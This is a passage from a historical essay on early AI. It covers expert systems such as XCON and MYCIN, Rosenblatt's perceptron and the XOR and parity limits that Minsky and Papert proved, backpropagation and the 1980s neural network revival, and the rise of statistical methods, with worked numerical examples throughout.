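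In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's results for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. When they found a mistake, the developers changed the rules responsible and ran the order again. This didn't require anyone to understand the whole system, only to find the step that had gone wrong and know what should have happened instead. In a medical study in the 1990s, researchers rejected a more accurate neural network partly because they could not check it in this way.

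This kind of understanding usually came after a mistake. Once an expert had noticed a bad configuration, the developers could explain and correct it, but they had not foreseen it, even though they had written every rule. Hand-written rules made single decisions easier to explain than those of a trained network, but they were much less helpful for predicting what thousands of rules would do together.

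### Do experts have rules to give?

Writing the rules was slow partly because experts had trouble stating what they knew. XCON's experts could describe ordinary cases, but often remembered an exception only when they saw a diagram that violated it. Doctors gave Clancey slow and tentative justifications for rules they followed every day, much as Samuel's checkers masters had struggled to explain their moves. Clancey thought experienced doctors had no need to go through the steps between symptom and conclusion, since these stay the same from case to case, so he did not think they were hiding their reasoning.

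Starting with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist in following rules, even unconscious ones. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart applied this argument to expert systems. They wrote that when a knowledge engineer presses an expert for rules, the expert has to go back to being a beginner and recite rules he no longer uses. A program built from those rules might be competent, but it would not have the expert's skill.

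Papert, who later criticized perceptrons, answered Dreyfus's early work in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he attacked and of treating early programs' failures as limits on what any machine could do. Dreyfus had emphasized a chess program's loss to a ten-year-old, but he himself lost to the chess program Mac Hack in 1967.

Dreyfus's defeat by Mac Hack showed how risky it was to infer from his account of human skill what a program could not achieve. It did not refute the account itself, since Mac Hack did not play as people do. MYCIN's evaluation counts against Dreyfus in the same way, because rules were enough to match specialists at one narrow task. His view holds up better for explanations. MYCIN's answer to HOW accurately described how the program had reached its diagnosis, but the doctor who had supplied the rule might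 have reached the same diagnosis quite differently.

### Boom and collapse

The success of XCON helped convince companies that they could profit from writing down what their experts knew. Governments invested too, and in 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers for logical reasoning. Firms such as Symbolics sold expensive machines designed to run LISP. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, as ordinary workstations could by then run the same software for much less. Around the end of the decade, many companies also gave up expert systems because they found them costly to maintain and unreliable in cases their developers had not considered.

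The collapse is poor evidence about how well people understood the programs, because cheaper hardware and inflated promises caused much of it. Maintenance is the part that bears on understanding, since every change required someone who knew what the existing rules were for. DEC could justify that expense with savings in the tens of millions of dollars. A company with a smaller problem also had to pay people to maintain its rules, but had less to gain from them.

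## The perceptron: what it could learn and why most researchers dropped it

The slowest part of building an expert system was getting specialists to state their rules. Two decades earlier, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had proposed a machine that needed no such rules. *The Perceptron* (1958) described a network that would learn to sort pictures from examples, without anyone deciding what its inner parts should stand for.

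### A machine wired at random

Rosenblatt started from the question of how the brain stores memories. He thought it stores them as changes in its connections that make some responses more likely than others, a view he called "connectionist". Some theorists believed instead that the brain stores coded images of what it perceives, so anyone who knew the code could in principle read an animal's memories from its wiring. Rosenblatt thought there were no such images, and therefore no code to read. He also assumed that the most important networks are largely random at birth. He used probability theory because symbolic logic was poorly suited to networks whose exact wiring nobody knew.

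Rosenblatt also designed machines differently from symbolic modelers. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a history based partly on interviews with the researchers, quotes his own comparison of the two methods. A symbolic modeler first defines what the model should do and then builds a machine that does it, whereas Rosenblatt specified a network only in part and then tried to find out what it could do.

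His group built the Mark I perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo in the late 1950s, with US Navy money. The machine filled a room and had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. The sensors fed 512 *association units*, each wired to up to 40 sensors, mostly chosen at random. An association unit fired if its incoming signals added up to its threshold. This wiring stayed fixed. Eight *response units* gave the machine's answer by adding up weighted signals from the association units. Learning changed only these weights. A motor turned a dial to set each weight.

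In Samuel's checkers program, every learned weight belonged to a feature that Samuel had named. Each weight in the Mark I belonged instead to an association unit that responded to a random, unnamed scatter of points, so anyone could read the weights off the dials but learn little from them. The Mark I was tiny by later standards, so size alone cannot explain why learned systems are hard to interpret.

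In July 1958, before the Mark I existed, the Navy presented the project to the press with a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. The simulated perceptron correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or right of its field. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

The perceptron classified pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it could tell a square on the left from a square on the right but could not recognize them as the same shape. Rosenblatt admitted this limitation in print from the start.

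### The learning rule on a small problem

A single response unit with two inputs is enough to show how the perceptron learned. Suppose the light inside a car should come on if the left door is open, the right door is open, or both are. This is the logical function OR. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the left door is open and 0 if it is closed, and let *x*₂ do the same for the right door. The unit turns the light on if

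*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than 0.

The number *b* replaces the threshold. It is the weight of an extra input that is always 1, so the unit can learn its threshold in the same way as its other weights. The rule is the one that trained the ice sign, but with steps of 1 instead of 0.2. The weights of the inputs that are on go up if the light is wrongly off, and down if it is wrongly on. Every correction also changes *b*, because its input is always on.

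All three weights start at 0, and the cases come in the order no doors, right door, left door, both doors. The table shows every correction.

| Pass | Open doors | Sum | Light | *w*₁, *w*₂, *b* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | wrongly off | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | wrongly on | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | left | 0 | wrongly off | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | wrongly on | 1, 1, 0 |

On the fourth pass the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the light is right every time.

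### What the convergence theorem promises

Rosenblatt's *convergence theorem* guarantees that if some set of weights gives the right answer in every case, and every case keeps coming up, the learning rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts with. Marvin Minsky later told a journalist that he had not believed this at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

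The proof shows that the corrections must eventually stop. Each correction moves the weights at least a fixed distance in the direction of any set of weights that solves the problem. Because the rule makes a correction only after a wrong answer, the overall length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grows no faster than the square root of the number of corrections. The distance moved in one direction cannot exceed the overall length, but it would if the corrections went on forever.

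If the weights start at zero, the number of corrections is at most *R*²/*γ*². *R* is the length of the longest input, and *γ* is the smallest margin by which a known solution gets a case right, divided by the length of that solution. For the car light, the longest input is (1, 1, 1), so *R*² is 3. The weights 1, 1 and −0.5 solve the problem with a smallest margin of 0.5 and have a length of 1.5, so *γ* is 1/3. The limit is therefore 27 corrections, and the run above needed four.

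The theorem applies only if a solution exists, which was hard to know beforehand with the Mark I's random wiring. It guarantees that training will end after a finite number of steps, but that number can be enormous. It doesn't specify which solution the rule will find, because that depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. It also covers only the training examples, so a perceptron that classifies all of those pictures correctly may still misclassify a new one.

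### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Now take a staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up. This function is called *exclusive-or*, or XOR. A single unit would need weights that satisfy four conditions:

- both switches down, light off: *b* ≤ 0
- only the second up, light on: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- only the first up, light on: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
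- both up, light off: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two "on" conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, while adding the two "off" conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no such weights exist.

The learning rule cannot detect this. If it starts from zero and takes the cases in the order listed, it ends its second pass with the weights −1, 0 and 1. On the third pass it gets all four cases wrong, and its four corrections return it to the same weights, so it repeats that pass forever.

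Adding one *hidden unit* between the switches and the response unit solves the problem. Suppose each switch has a weight of 1 and the response unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit fires only when both switches are up, and its signal has a weight of −2. With one switch up, the sum is 1, so the light is on. With both up, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the light is off.

Popular accounts often credit *Perceptrons* (1969), by Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, with discovering this problem. Lehigh University's exhibit page on the book, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, lists XOR as one of the main flaws the book identified. But researchers had known about the problem for years. J. K. Hawkins used XOR in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of a single layer. The remedy was even older, since McCulloch and Pitts had proved in 1943 that networks of threshold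 units can compute any logical function (Liu 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*).

The XOR proof did not rule out XOR on the Mark I, because an association unit wired to two sensors could fire when both were lit, like the hidden unit above. Minsky and Papert had to prove something harder to show that perceptrons had serious limits.

### Parity and connectedness

The perceptrons in Minsky and Papert's book have one layer of adjustable weights and no loops. Each association unit can compute any function of the points it receives input from, but those points can cover only part of the retina. Minsky and Papert studied two versions of this restriction. In one, the *order* of the perceptron limits how many points a unit can receive input from, wherever they are. In the other, all of a unit's points must fit inside a circle of fixed diameter. Some restriction was necessary,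 because a unit that received input from the whole retina could compute the answer itself.

*Parity* is whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina.

The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are lit. If some set of weights worked, the average of that set over all rearrangements of the points would also work. The response unit's sum would then depend only on *m*, the number of lit points. If no association unit sees more than *k* points, this sum is a polynomial in *m* of degree *k* or less, so it can cross the threshold at most *k* times. But for parity the sum must be below the threshold at 0, above it at 1, below it at 2 and so on. On a retina of *n* points it crosses the threshold *n* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.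 With two points and *k* = 1, this is the XOR proof again, since a straight line cannot rise above the threshold and then fall back below it.

Each association unit in the Mark I was connected to at most 40 of its 400 sensors, so no setting of the machine's weights could have made it compute the parity of all 400 (whether the number of lit sensors was odd or even).

A figure is *connected* if it is all in one piece. A figure might consist of three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one.

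| Left link | Right link | Figure | Response unit's sum should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| to top | to top | bottom bar loose | low |
| to bottom | to top | in one piece | high |
| to top | to bottom | in one piece | high |
| to bottom | to bottom | top bar loose | low |

If the bars are longer than the diameter limit, no association unit can receive input from both ends. The sum therefore consists of a part that depends only on the left link, a part that depends only on the right link, and a constant part. Together, the two "high" rows contain the same parts as the two "low" rows, so both pairs must have the same total, even though the high rows need a larger one. This is the same kind of contradiction as with XOR. It arises because each unit can respond correctly to what is at its own end, but whether the figure is in one piece depends on both ends together.

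If each unit can take input from only a limited number of points, a perceptron with a small retina can still compute whether a figure is connected, but the limit must rise as the retina grows. On a 100 by 100 grid, some units would need input from many hundreds of points.

An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily. To test parity, it counts the points. To test connectedness, it marks one lit point, keeps marking the lit neighbors of marked points until none are left, and then checks whether any lit point is still unmarked. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these problems too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. This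 is a good defense of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker one of the perceptron as a practical machine.

### Several layers

None of these proofs applies to networks with several layers of adjustable weights, about which Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and wrote that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem. Block complained that they had treated a "temporary handhold" as the final structure.

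Rosenblatt and his colleagues already knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they lacked a way to train them. In a single layer, each weight feeds directly into the answer, so the error determines which way to change it. When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, it is not obvious which hidden unit should have behaved differently.

In 1960, Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford University, and his student Marcian Hoff developed another learning rule for single units. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, it made larger corrections for larger errors. Widrow's group then tried to extend it to several layers. They could train the first layer if the second was fixed, but they found no general rule for training both. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," Widrow told Olazaran. Researchers did not widely adopt a method that worked, backpropagation, until the 1980s.

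### Did the book end the research?

Minsky and Papert's book is usually blamed for ending neural network research. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, says that people's interpretation of the book's theorems led them to abandon neural networks almost completely for over a decade. *The Perceptron* (2026), a magazine article from the Indian Institute of Science, gives scientific rivalry as a key reason neural networks took so long to succeed.

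Minsky and Rosenblatt were rivals. They had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and people remembered their quarrels at conferences as entertaining to watch. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons* and to a wish to stop money going to applications he considered misleading. In 1981 Minsky told a journalist that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, and that it "put a stop to those".

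But two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before the book came out, and only Rosenblatt's continued. Widrow's group moved to adaptive filters and antennas in about 1965, where the same learning rule worked very well and later helped cancel echoes on telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had built Minos, the largest neural network machine of the period. By 1966 the group's money was running out and its members saw little prospect of further progress. They learned LISP from one of Minsky's former students and began work on Shakey, a mobile robot with symbolic software.

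The book's arguments could still have influenced researchers before it was published. Minsky had published criticism of perceptrons in 1961, and he had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky and Papert also circulated one chapter early, in *Linear Separation and Learning* (1968), but both groups had left by then. In interviews with Olazaran, the people who left mainly talked about the obstacles in their own work. Widrow considered the book's theorems "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was already working on more complicated networks.

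Symbolic AI also had more money. An official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, recalled that it could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford, where symbolic AI was strong. The naval official said that Rosenblatt never attracted sums that large, and was sure he had been failing to attract more money well before the book appeared, but doubted that more money would necessarily have brought more progress. The head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, however, recalled grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which shrank within a few years until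 very little was left in the last months of Rosenblatt's life. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Exaggeration can hardly explain why perceptron research collapsed while symbolic AI survived, although some people blame Rosenblatt's extravagant claims. Herbert Simon, a symbolic AI researcher, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years.

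Olazaran argues that the winning side produced the "official" reading of *Perceptrons*, which treated the book as proof that neural networks in general were hopeless. The book's theorems did not support that reading, but it helped establish symbolic AI as the only serious approach. In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon even counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. By then neural network research, the main competitor, had lost most of its researchers and funding.

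Olazaran's account explains well how people came to treat a theorem about single-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks. But he also claims that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, and so cannot explain why it ended that way. His own interviews count against this claim. Widrow's group stopped because they could not train several layers, and a better reputation or a larger grant would not have given them a method for doing so.

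The book probably did more to keep newcomers out than to drive existing researchers away. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, remembered its dampening effect and its authors' hostility. Others, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, also continued their work. Meanwhile, AI as a whole was growing. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Most of the prominent laboratories that newcomers could join or imitate worked on symbolic AI.

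### What the theory explained

In their introduction, Minsky and Papert complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "local" so loosely that the machines they described belonged to mythology. They saw some merit in these ideas but wanted "a clear, sharp theory" of them. Their book is almost entirely mathematics. Liu notes that it contains no empirical results and that only two chapters are about learning. The rest is about what a perceptron could compute if someone gave it the best possible weights.

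Minsky and Papert had a new way to predict what a machine would do. Shannon could have predicted his chess machine's move only by carrying out its calculation. They could predict that a perceptron would fail at parity before anyone had trained it and without knowing any of its weights. They could also explain that it would fail because no unit received input from enough of the picture, whether the machine had eight response units or eight million.

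The theory was much less informative about tasks that a perceptron *could* learn. It did not predict which new pictures a trained machine would get wrong, and it could not explain why the Mark I had misclassified a particular picture. Anyone who wanted to know would have had to trace the signals through as many as 20,480 random wires, and the resulting long sum would still not have given a reason.

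The perceptron's limits were hard to establish, even though Minsky and Papert knew exactly how the machine worked and it was about the simplest learning machine anyone had built. They strongly suspected that perceptrons could not tell whether a figure was connected, but needed many months to prove it. Papert recalled that other conjectures took years, and that some turned out to be false. They had no comparable theorems for the networks with several layers that Rosenblatt wanted to build next.

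## Backpropagation and how far the field had moved by 2000

Widrow's group gave up on networks with several layers because they could not work out which hidden unit had caused a wrong answer. *Backpropagation* works this out by calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the network's error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method researchers call *gradient descent*.

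### One step of training

The perceptron's units either fired or did not. A slight change in a weight usually makes no difference to such a unit until, at some point, its answer flips, so there is no gradual effect to measure. Backpropagation needs units that respond smoothly. The usual choice in the 1980s was the logistic function,

output = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)),

where *s* is the unit's weighted sum, including its bias. The output is 0.5 when *s* is 0, and it approaches 1 or 0 as *s* becomes large in the positive or negative direction. Its rate of change is output × (1 − output), which is 0.25 in the middle and almost nothing at the ends. Terrence Sejnowski, one of the researchers who revived neural networks, told Olazaran that the old and new units behave very similarly but that mathematically the difference is "like night to day".

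Suppose a network has to learn to turn on the staircase light only when exactly one of two switches is up. Each switch feeds into both hidden units, A and B, which feed into the output unit. The starting weights in the table keep the arithmetic simple, though a real network would start with small random ones. The last two columns come from the calculation below.

| Connection | Starting weight | Effect on the error | New weight |
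|---|---|---|---|
| first switch to A | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.575 |
| second switch to A | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| bias of A | −1 | 0.025 | −1.025 |
| first switch to B | −0.3 | −0.0125 | −0.2875 |
| second switch to B | 0.5 | −0.0125 | 0.5125 |
| bias of B | −0.2 | −0.0125 | −0.1875 |
| A to output | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.7375 |
| B to output | −0.4 | 0.0625 | −0.4625 |
| bias of output | −0.2 | 0.125 | −0.325 |

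When both switches are up, the light should be off, so the desired output is 0. In the *forward pass*, the network computes its output for this case. A's sum is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, so A's output is 0.5. B's sum is −0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0, so its output is also 0.5. The output unit's sum is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0, so the network's output is 0.5. The error is half the square of the difference between the actual and desired outputs, or ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

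The *backward pass* relies on the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change along a chain of effects multiply. If a car burns 0.1 liters per kilometer and covers 80 kilometers per hour, it burns 8 liters per hour. The weight from A to the output affects the error through a chain of this kind:

- the error changes with the output at a rate of 0.5, the difference between the actual and desired outputs
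- the output changes with the unit's sum at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- the sum changes with the weight at a rate of 0.5, which is A's output

The product is 0.0625. The first two rates are the same for every weight that feeds the output unit, so the procedure multiplies them once and keeps the result, 0.125, as the output unit's *error signal*.

The procedure calculates A's error signal by sending 0.125 back through A's connection to the output and multiplying it by that connection's weight and by A's own rate of change: 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.025. B's signal is 0.125 × (−0.4) × 0.25 = −0.0125. A's positive signal means that A should have been less active. B's signal is negative because its connection to the output is negative, so B should have been more active. Multiplying each signal by the input on a connection, here always 1, gives the effect of that connection's weight on the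 error. If a hidden unit feeds several units, the procedure adds the signals that come back from all of them, and in a deeper network it repeats the calculation layer by layer.

Finally, the procedure multiplies each effect by a number called the *learning rate* and subtracts the result from the weight. The table uses a learning rate of 1. With the new weights, the network's answer falls from 0.5 to 0.449, which is closer to 0. But its answer when only the first switch is up also falls, from 0.493 to 0.446, although it should be 1. One remedy is to add up the effects over all four cases before changing any weights. Either way, training takes many small steps.

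Someone could find the same nine effects by changing each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network, but a network with 10,000 weights would then need 10,000 runs for a single step. The backward pass finds all the effects with about as much computation as one more run.

### Who discovered it

In 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published a general way to calculate, in one backward sweep, how every step of a long computation affects its result. He was studying rounding errors, not neural networks. Engineers designing control systems had used similar calculations in the 1960s, and Rosenblatt had written about "back-propagating" errors in 1962 without finding a satisfactory way to do it.

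Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard University, saw that such a method could train networks with several layers. He told Olazaran that in about 1970 he took the idea to Minsky, who replied that everyone who modeled neurons used McCulloch and Pitts's on-off units and that the work was not promising. Werbos then wrote a clear 20-page account for his thesis committee. By his recollection, one member agreed that the method would work but thought it too slight for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis applied it to political forecasting instead. Olazaran also interviewed Minsky, who remembered the visit. Minsky called the idea "certainly trivial" and said he had thought it impractical because such methods were slow and usually got stuck.

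By the mid-1980s David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had each developed a similar method. So had David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, whose version became the standard one. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached them by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after their work appeared.

The calculus was already known, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that hidden units trained with it came to represent useful features that nobody had specified. They also had evidence that the method usually worked. Gradient descent can get stuck in a *local minimum*, a set of weights that no small change improves although much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by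 Error Propagation*, reported hundreds of training runs on exclusive-or, of which only two got stuck. In both, the network answered 0.5 for two of the four cases, and further training only made its weights larger.

Their explanation was that each extra connection adds a weight, which gives the network another direction in which to move, and some of these directions lead around a barrier that would trap a smaller network. They had observed this in experiments but had not proved it. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem had guaranteed that a perceptron would find a solution if one existed, but backpropagation had no such guarantee. In Lipton's terms, the new networks lacked the perceptron's algorithmic transparency. People gave up this form of understanding in the 1980s, when networks were small enough to draw on a page.

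### Why networks returned

The revival had begun before backpropagation became known. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which every unit is connected to every other, with the same weight in both directions. The units update one at a time, each switching on or off according to the weighted sum of its inputs. Hopfield showed that every switch lowers a quantity he called energy, so the network must eventually come to rest. With suitable weights, it comes to rest in patterns stored in it, so it can often restore a whole pattern from a damaged version. Hopfield found that recall became unreliable beyond about 15 patterns per 100 units. Physicists knew the mathematics from the study of magnets, and many of them joined the field.

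Backpropagation reached most readers through the Parallel Distributed Processing group, whose leading members included the psychologists Rumelhart and James McClelland. The first volume of their *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) also had chapters by Hinton, Sejnowski and Smolensky. The group was largely interested in the human mind, so neural networks returned partly as models of human psychology.

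The program NETtalk did much to publicize the method. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained it to pronounce English text from examples. According to Olazaran, it reached 95 percent accuracy on its training words and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written pronunciation rules, did better. But researchers were impressed that NETtalk had taken a summer to develop, while DECtalk had taken about 15 years. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, objected that the part of DECtalk comparable to NETtalk had taken only three years.

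Cheaper computers are a common explanation for the revival, but Minsky and Papert disagreed about it. Minsky told Olazaran that the computers of 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive for backpropagation. Papert wrote that the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. His point is convincing for exclusive-or, which needs only a handful of weights. NETtalk needed about 12 hours on a 1980s minicomputer, so cheaper machines mattered more as the tasks grew.

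Disappointment with expert systems can't explain the start of the revival either, because it came later. *Parallel Distributed Processing* appeared in 1986, the year attendance at AI conferences peaked, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The disappointment probably did make it easier for neural networks to attract money and students.

The field grew fast. About 60 people attended a meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara in 1985, and 160 attended the next one, in Utah in 1986. The first large international conference, in San Diego in 1987, drew 1,500, and the second drew 2,200. Olazaran cites a study of published papers that estimated the number of researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. At the Utah meeting, a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Widrow, who had spent two decades on adaptive filters, was in the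 room, but nobody recognized him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

In 1988 a study sponsored by DARPA (formerly ARPA), symbolic AI's main source of money, proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years. The manager in charge, Jasper Lupo, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research, Craig Fields, admitted that this was a gamble. The agency believed that large networks would do well on large problems even though small networks had achieved little on small ones, and Fields said the theory was "not good enough" to support that belief.

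Most of the researchers in the neural network revival had not come from symbolic AI. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, 34 percent had a background in electrical engineering, 19 percent in physical science and only 18 percent in computer science. Three-quarters had entered the field since 1984. Relatively few symbolic AI researchers switched to neural networks at first, and the revival added a new community alongside the old one.

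### Reading handwritten digits

The first well-known practical success was reading handwritten digits. People write a 7 or a 4 in so many ways that rules for recognizing them are hard to state, but examples are easy to collect and label. The US Postal Service wanted to read ZIP codes automatically and supplied Bell Laboratories with digits from real envelopes.

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues published results for a network trained by backpropagation on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. It misread 0.14 percent of the training digits and 5 percent of 2,007 new ones. Because a sorting machine can leave doubtful cases to a person, the group also measured how many digits the network would have to reject to get its error rate on the rest down to 1 percent, and found that it was about 12 percent.

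The designers had built some knowledge of images into the network. Each unit in the first hidden layer received input from a patch of 5 by 5 points, and 64 units in different places shared the same 25 weights. A group of units that learned to detect a short diagonal stroke, for example, could therefore detect it anywhere in the picture. This sharing left fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers for nearly 65,000 connections. The designers had chosen where the network would look for features and had assumed that a feature useful in one place would be useful in others, but the network learned the features themselves during training.

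By 1998 a larger network of the same kind, LeNet-5, misread only 0.95 percent of 10,000 test digits from another collection. Two years earlier, NCR had put Bell Laboratories' digit recognition into its check-reading machines, according to Communications of the ACM. So by the mid-1990s banks were relying on a system whose most important numbers nobody had set by hand. They knew its error rate and could have a person check the doubtful cases, but they didn't know why it read a particular scrawl as a 3.

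### Minsky and Papert reply

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had presented their method as an answer to *Perceptrons*, and wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about networks with several layers was misplaced. Minsky and Papert reissued the book in 1988 with a new epilogue that disputed this. Olazaran quotes their main complaint, that backpropagation is just an efficient way to do hill-climbing, the old method of improving a system by small steps. They wrote that in the early days of cybernetics everybody knew that hill-climbing works on easy problems and almost always becomes impractical on large ones. They had seen no theory to suggest that the new networks would be different.

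They used the revivalists' own results as evidence. A network had learned to compute parity for four inputs, but only after 2,825 passes through the 16 possible cases, or 45,200 presentations. "Is this a good result or a bad result?" they asked, and answered that nobody could tell without knowing why the network needed so many presentations. They also argued that networks with several layers would be no better than perceptrons at recognizing whether a figure is connected.

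Papert developed the same point in "One AI or Many?", written the same year. He took the network that had learned exclusive-or in 2,232 presentations, called it Exor, and asked whether it was smart or stupid. An enthusiast could be impressed that it had learned at all, while a skeptic could be struck by how slowly it had learned. Papert wanted a theory of tasks that would explain why this one took 2,232 presentations and predict which others would take more or fewer.

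Papert thought the network learned slowly partly because it had to learn both to answer yes when only the first input is on and to answer yes when only the second is on. Each is much easier to learn alone. In *Perceptrons* he and Minsky had proved that, in certain situations, combining tasks in one network can raise the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. Enthusiasts admired networks for spreading each piece of knowledge over many connections, but Papert suspected that this also made them slow. He wrote that recent connectionist theories might be "built on quicksand", because nobody had shown that results on toy problems would hold for problems of realistic size.

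Papert also rejected the idea that either side had found the one mechanism of intelligence, comparing this to explaining a tiger's stripes by studying how life began. He attributed the revival of neural networks largely to a change in intellectual fashion, away from hard-edged rationalism and towards anything that seemed holistic or biological.

The epilogue's forecast was too pessimistic. Hill-climbing did not break down on larger problems as Minsky and Papert had feared it would, and the networks that succeeded after 2012 used gradient descent on a far larger scale. But Rumelhart and his colleagues could not have known this in 1986, when their evidence came mostly from small experiments. Minsky and Papert were right that nobody could explain why training worked when it did, or predict how long a network would take to learn a new task. DARPA's deputy director of research, who was funding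 the experiments, agreed with them about the theory.

### Did the field move from symbols to networks?

The third premise of the common argument is that the field moved from symbolic programs to trained networks. The best quantitative evidence that it had done so by the 1990s is a citation study by Cardon and colleagues. They collected 65,522 publications that mentioned symbolic topics and 106,278 that mentioned connectionist ones, and compared how many works each group cited from each period. Symbolic work was ahead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work was clearly ahead from the mid-1990s.

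These results depend on how the researchers searched. Cardon and colleagues' published search terms include "expert system", "minimax" and "Prolog" for symbolic AI, and "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network" for connectionism. Neither list includes the statistical methods that spread in the 1990s, so the study could not detect a move from symbols to statistics. It also counted papers from every discipline, including any in which an engineer or a chemist used a neural network as a tool. The chart starts in 1935, before there was any AI literature, so it apparently dates works by when they were published, not when they were cited. If so, papers from the deep learning boom of the 2010s that cite work from the 1990s make the 1990s look more connectionist than the decade seemed at the time.

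According to a history in Communications of the ACM, however, neural networks attracted a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig devoted one of 27 chapters to them in the textbook that most students used from 1995, and gave special attention to methods based on probability.

One such method came from speech recognition. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to encode what linguists know about English. Their program used a *hidden Markov model*, which treats the sound of speech as the result of a hidden sequence of words and searches for the most probable sequence. This requires counts of how often one word follows another. If "recognize" comes before "speech" much more often than before "beach", the program will rank "speech" as more probable when the sound is unclear. Counting such pairs takes a lot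 of text, and IBM got much of it from 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammar rules in mainstream language processing.

Another came from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, whose *Bayesian networks* are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each link. They are not neural networks. If a person draws the diagram, its parts have meanings, and the program can support a conclusion by showing the links that led to it. Pearl used probability theory in place of improvised measures of doubt such as MYCIN's certainty factors.

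The *support vector machine*, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed at Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s, competed directly with neural networks. Like a perceptron, it separates two classes with a weighted sum. A perceptron stops at any weights that separate the examples, but a support vector machine finds the ones that leave the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. When no weighted sum of the inputs can separate the classes, the machine can add products of inputs to the sum. In exclusive-or, the product *x*₁*x*₂ is 1 only when both switches are up, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is 1 when exactly one is up and 0 otherwise. The product replaces a hidden unit and needs no training. A mathematical shortcut called a *kernel* lets the machine use huge numbers of such products without computing each one.

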